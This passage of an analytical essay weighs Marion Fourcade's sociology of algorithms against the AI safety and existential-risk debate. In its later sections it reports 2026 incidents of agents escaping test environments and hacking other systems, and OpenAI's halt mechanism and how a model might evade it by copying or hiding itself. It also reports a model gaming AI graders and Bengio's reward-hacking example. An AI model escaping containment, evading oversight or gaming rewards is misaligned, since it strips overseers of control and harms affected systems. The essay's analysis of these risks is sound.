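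Models can do better with special training. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), researchers trained models further on publication records from eight disciplines. These models were better at distinguishing stronger research ideas from weaker ones than either the leading general models or experienced human gatekeepers. Farrell could answer that they had learned the conventional judgment of what journals tend to accept, and not necessarily how to recognize original work. But human reviewers also learn their taste from what their field accepts.

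A model's verdict can also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. On a subset that experts had relabelled, Llama 3.3, an older open model, identified 5.4 per cent of the weak proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6 per cent with a stricter one. With the stricter prompt it also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals, all of which it had accepted with the standard prompt. A reviewer who delegates the job to a model can therefore greatly influence the verdict through the wording of the prompt, perhaps without noticing.

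So Farrell's first claim was reasonable in 2024 but looks too broad now. Models are still poor at choosing between safety proposals, though they can do well in fields with a long record of past choices to train them on.

### What has aged, and what has not

The most dated part of the essay is its description of LLMs, which Fourcade and Farrell called "non-intelligent" and mindless. They also borrowed the writer Dan Davies's remark that LLMs tend to produce "maximally unsurprising outcomes", which no longer describes what the models can do. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reports a test on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra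 answered 98 per cent correctly, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Models also carry out long software projects. Whether they have minds is a separate question.

Large language models' abilities remain uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. This resembles Fourcade and Farrell's picture of a machine that supplies the expected words.

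Farrell has kept to a similar view in later work, including a 2025 article in *Science* on large models as cultural and social technologies, which Fourcade did not co-write. In their reply to Chorev and other reviewers, Fourcade and Healy mention LLMs, along with search, in their remark about public provision. That remark concerns ownership and doesn't affect the argument about ritual, since a manager could just as easily hand an appraisal to a publicly owned model.

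The claim about legitimacy does not depend on the models being unintelligent. If the manager had secretly paid a brilliant consultant to write the review, the employee would still feel cheated on finding out, however good the review was, because the manager owed her some attention and had not given it. The same applies to a review written by a cleverer model. A cleverer model may even make matters worse, since better text is harder to tell from a careful manager's own.

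Some experimental evidence supports this. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite a 2023 study by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, which found that people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Light use, such as correcting the spelling, did not have this effect, so people seem to object more to the writer's lack of thought than to the use of AI. But an apology is mainly meant to be sincere, while an employee may want other things from an appraisal, such as accuracy.

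The researchers in the GPT-4 study knew that a machine had written their feedback, and more than half found it helpful. But they had asked for the feedback, and no publication depended on it. Liang and colleagues insist that official reviewers should read the manuscript and form their own view.

Fourcade's work with Healy gives another reason for doubt. They argue that people accept scores as fair partly because scores look objective, and an employee whose manager has favourites might prefer a machine's appraisal for the same reason. The two arguments are compatible if people resent a machine's judgment when it is passed off as a person's. A review with the manager's name on it implies that the manager has thought about the employee, whereas people don't expect a credit score to show that the bank cares. A firm that openly used a model for appraisals might therefore keep its employees' trust,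 but it would also be ranking them in a way that Fourcade and Healy consider hard to dispute.

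## Her work and the dispute over existential risk

Fourcade does not appear to have commented publicly on AI safety, superintelligence or existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Her position can only be inferred from her work on other subjects. Several of her co-authors have taken sides in the dispute, but only on their own behalf.

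The dispute is roughly between AI safety researchers and their critics, many of whom work in AI ethics. The safety researchers worry that very capable systems could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people. The critics reply that this danger is speculative, and that talking about it distracts from the harm AI already does and strengthens the companies building AI. Fourcade has written a lot about present harms, but that doesn't mean she agrees with the critics about everything else.

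### The coding elite and the cybertariat

She comes closest to the dispute in *The Society of Algorithms* (2021), a research survey she wrote with Jenna Burrell. They argue that software has produced a new occupational class, the coding elite, which includes executives, investors and computer science professors as well as programmers. People move easily between these roles. Those who own the code have the most power, because they can hire programmers to write it.

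Burrell and Fourcade trace the elite's power partly to its technical control of the "digital means of production", meaning the software and data that other institutions now need. The elite also benefits from the work of a "cybertariat", a term from the labour researcher Ursula Huws. Some of these workers label images or remove violent posts for low pay. Others are unpaid, such as website visitors who may be labelling data when they click on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human. Schools, hospitals, banks and courts have adopted the elite's methods, so more of their decisions rest on statistical prediction, and the people affected sometimes resist.

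The article ends by cautioning against the wildest promises of artificial intelligence, though it acknowledges that algorithms are becoming more closely tied to social structures and to how people see themselves. The caution is out of date as a guide to what machines can do, because models have since completed mathematical proofs and long software projects that would have sounded like wild promises in 2021.

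The point about hidden labour has lasted better. In their 2025 article in *Science*, Farrell and colleagues noted that large models still depended on tens of thousands of people to rate their outputs. But hidden labour is weak evidence about capability, since a system can rely on badly paid raters and still outperform mathematicians.

Progress in AI may also change who belongs to the elite. If models write the code, programming skill gives a person less power, and owning the models and the computers they run on gives more. The elite would then be smaller and more powerful than the one Burrell and Fourcade described.

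### How close this comes to the AI ethics critique

Burrell took the argument about power further without Fourcade. She and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, edited *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. Hendrix (2024) interviewed the editors and two contributors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, where Metcalf gave the example that earlier reviewers of several of the papers had more or less told their authors not to name power.

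Some contributors criticise the idea of existential risk directly. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI to movements that include transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies, and that their founders took from these movements the belief that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied the AI safety community as a close-knit group with generous funders. A related Crooked Timber post, *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), connects fears of rogue AI with longtermism, a concern for the very distant future. This history helps explain who paid to spread the idea of existential risk, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea is true.

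Henry Farrell compared the quarrel over AI to a religious schism between a sect that worships progress and a sect terrified of godlike machines in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published in *The Economist* in December 2023. In the more sober *Science* article, he, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that enthusiasts and "doomers" both mistakenly treat large models as intelligent agents. They compare a model to a market or a library catalogue, which also lets people use information that others have gathered, and they say the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems".

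Like these critics, Fourcade studies harms that are already happening, asks who owns the systems, and distrusts the industry's promises. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues, much as she does, that chatbots and agents continue a pattern already seen in automated banking and hiring decisions, in which the organisations using the technology gain power over the people subject to it.

She stops short of the rest of the critique. Nothing in *The Society of Algorithms* or *The Ordinal Society* requires the view that fear of extinction is a distraction or that companies encourage it for their own benefit. Some of the critics also dismiss the technology, but her work does not depend on doing so. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has been a marketing term since 1956 and lumps together things as different as protein modelling, translation and chess programs.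 Fourcade's account of scoring does not depend on whether Bender is right, because a lender's model, however clever or crude, changes people's lives once the lender acts on it. Her account also gives no reason to expect AI to remain weak, so someone could accept all of it and still think that a future system might get out of control.

### Is the danger too speculative?

El Louadi (2025) makes a recent version of this objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which criticizes two 2025 publications that predict disaster from superintelligence. He describes their argument as a series of steps in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and then turns out to have lethally wrong goals, and he disputes each step. This approach is sensible because a conclusion that depends on several doubtful steps is less likely to be true than any one of them.

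Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about catastrophic risk, breaks the problem up in a similar way. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers for four probabilities. A is that the means to build a very dangerous system come within reach. B is that someone then uses them to do harm deliberately, and C is that someone builds a system whose goals are wrong by accident. D is that existing defences protect us anyway. The risk is then roughly

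P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Suppose a reader puts A at 50 per cent, B at 10, C at 20 and D at 90. The chance that B or C happens is 28 per cent, and the overall risk is 1.4 per cent. If the reader trusts our defences less and lowers D to 50 per cent, the risk rises to 7 per cent. These inputs are invented, and anyone's would be guesses, but the formula still helps two people find out what they disagree about.

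Bengio accepts that nobody can do statistics on past extinctions of humanity. In autumn 2023 he told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that people have to judge dangerous scenarios before they happen, and that regulation is a kind of insurance policy. He prefers the term "loss of control" to "existential risk" because control can be lost by degrees, just as an escaped animal may do little damage or a lot, depending on how powerful it is.

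The *Science* article has a better argument than the charge of speculation. Farrell and his co-authors admit that an artificial system could in principle become an intelligent agent, since human brains achieve this, but they deny that large models are becoming one. People and animals act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals, whereas large models, they say, sample and generate text and images, and "scaling" won't change this.

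That position was easier to defend in March 2025 than it is now. Companies have since built large models into agents that carry out long tasks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account (December 2026) of a Bloomberg report on the European response.

Farrell and his co-authors could reply that these agents still don't choose their own goals as a person does. But a system can cause trouble without choosing its own goals if it pursues an assigned task by means that nobody authorised. Bengio described one way this could happen in the 2023 interview. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results its trainers approve, and the system may learn to get the reward in a way they never intended, such as taking control of the keyboard they use to record their approval.

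The incidents are therefore evidence for something like Bengio's C, on a small scale. They are much less informative about D, because nobody knows how well today's defences would hold against a far more capable system.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

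The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Throughout, people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, criticizes Hoes for referring to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, but treats the finding as more credible because she is hardly a supporter of the safety camp.

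This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but weaker evidence about institutions, which do have fixed budgets. A survey taken just after someone reads a headline can't show what a legislature puts on its agenda or which doctoral students get funding. Metcalf's complaint is about distraction at this institutional level. He told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views of the future that crowds out.

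Bengio thinks the choice between addressing present and future harms from AI is a false one. He compares it to climate change, where a country has to cut emissions and also adapt to the warming it can't prevent. He had worked on the social effects of AI for years before he began to warn about extinction, and he thinks the concentration of power underlies many of the present harms. His analogy still leaves room to argue over how to divide a budget, because money spent on sea walls can't be spent on wind farms, but a shortage of money is a poor reason to treat either problem as imaginary.

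### Does it strengthen the companies?

Critics have good reason for this suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. If governments respond with costly safety rules, large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Bengio himself suggests that perhaps only trustworthy people should be allowed to build the most powerful systems, which leaves open who would decide who is trustworthy and whether the industry's current leaders would qualify.

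His other proposals would suit the companies less. He wants governments to register large models and withdraw registration from unsafe ones. He would make it a crime to work towards AI that could overpower people and is designed to have its own interests. He has also suggested that public laboratories might be safer than private ones, because they would reduce the conflict between profit and safety. Whether fear of extinction helps the companies seems to depend on the policies it leads to.

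Farrell's more recent concern is who pays for research. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) points out that the Trump administration has sharply cut federal funding for social science while OpenAI and Anthropic promise large sums for studying the move to an AI economy. With Gopnik and Evans, he argues that the companies would rather smooth that transition than question it. This argument applies Burrell and Metcalf's thesis to a new field and does not depend on whether anyone fears extinction.

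In the same post he describes an outside mathematician who had an approach to a major problem. As Farrell tells it, OpenAI got there first by using millions of dollars' worth of computing over a few days, and then offered help, collaboration and credit. (OpenAI's researcher described the offer as a way of working together.) Farrell tells the story to show how predatory the relationship between laboratories and academics can become, and it does illustrate what the coding elite can do with its computers. It is also a story about a machine solving a major mathematical problem in days, which ought to trouble someone who dismisses the week's commentary on catastrophe as "bong-hit P(d00m)ing". (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster.)

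### Losing influence without a takeover

One argument from AI safety researchers resembles Fourcade's work much more than the usual stories of rogue machines do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Co-author David Krueger, a former student of Bengio's, worried about such risks a decade before Bengio did.

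They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied. Competition pushes them to hand more work to AI, since a company or army that insists on human staff may lose to one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the state that might have protected those workers.

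A hypothetical country shows how this might work. Taxes on wages provide 70% of its tax revenue, so a general strike soon leaves the government unable to pay the police, and it negotiates. Thirty years later, AI companies pay 90% of the taxes and wage earners pay 10%. The constitution is the same and everyone can still vote, but the government can wait out a general strike because it keeps most of its revenue.

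The closed feedback loops Fourcade describes, in which systems reclassify people without their knowledge, have a similar political effect. Institutions keep running while the people subject to them lose the means to object. In both accounts, nobody needs to intend harm, and people go along with each step because it is convenient. Both also treat an institution's responsiveness as dependent on how it works in practice, so it can disappear while the formal rules stay the same.

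Fourcade's account differs from that of Kulveit and his colleagues on whether institutions still need people. In hers, a platform depends on its users because it makes money from their data, attention and purchases. Users constantly supply it with information but have no say in how the platform uses it. Kulveit and his colleagues describe a world in which even this information may stop mattering, because people no longer produce or buy much. People an institution doesn't need have no leverage over it, not even the exploited user's threat to leave.

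The accounts also differ about who benefits. In Fourcade's account, the coding elite gains from the arrangement, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* the owners may eventually lose control too, because competition forces them to delegate decisions they can no longer follow.

Rich countries already look after many people who do no paid work, including pensioners, who often do rather well. This is the obvious objection to Kulveit and his colleagues, but it doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's labour mattered, because pensioners vote in countries that still depend on other people's labour. The argument is also a problem for Fourcade's hopes for universal programmes, since a state that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to fund such programmes. She hasn't addressed this, and her writing on social rights mostly assumes that the state can be persuaded.

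### The agents that got out

The official response to the 2026 incidents is a good test of the strengths and limits of Fourcade's approach. An analysis of the escaped agents using her approach would begin with who was in charge of the tests. The companies ran the tests on their own systems, and the public learned of the escapes because the companies disclosed them. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

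Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law. If they are right, the Commission's powers begin when a company sells a model, and these agents escaped during testing. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used its ordinary powers over unfair and deceptive business practices to subpoena both companies, and has reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, October 2026).

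The power to stop a system is also mostly private. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a separate episode in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume. A reader of *The Society of Algorithms* would notice that a few people inside one company made a decision of great public interest.

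The same reader would have more trouble with the 35 seconds. The halt may fail if nobody notices the problem in time, or if a capable model can copy itself elsewhere or hide what it is doing. These engineering problems would be just as hard for a public laboratory with excellent democratic oversight. Burrell and Fourcade base the coding elite's power on its technical control of software. When an agent breaks out of its test environment, that control has failed in that instance, and their theory doesn't obviously account for this.

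If engineers solved the problem of controlling very powerful AI systems, Fourcade's questions would become more pressing, because a company with perfect control of such a system would have more power than any coding elite she has described.

Burrell has come closer to the problem of control. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), she pointed out that machine learning can be opaque even to those who build it, a separate problem from trade secrets or the public's lack of training. She told Hendrix that she would rather see AI built for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, partly because people are much more likely to understand and control a tool with one purpose. Many people who worry about extinction would welcome that, but the leading companies are selling general-purpose agents, and a developer who builds only narrow tools does nothing to stop them.
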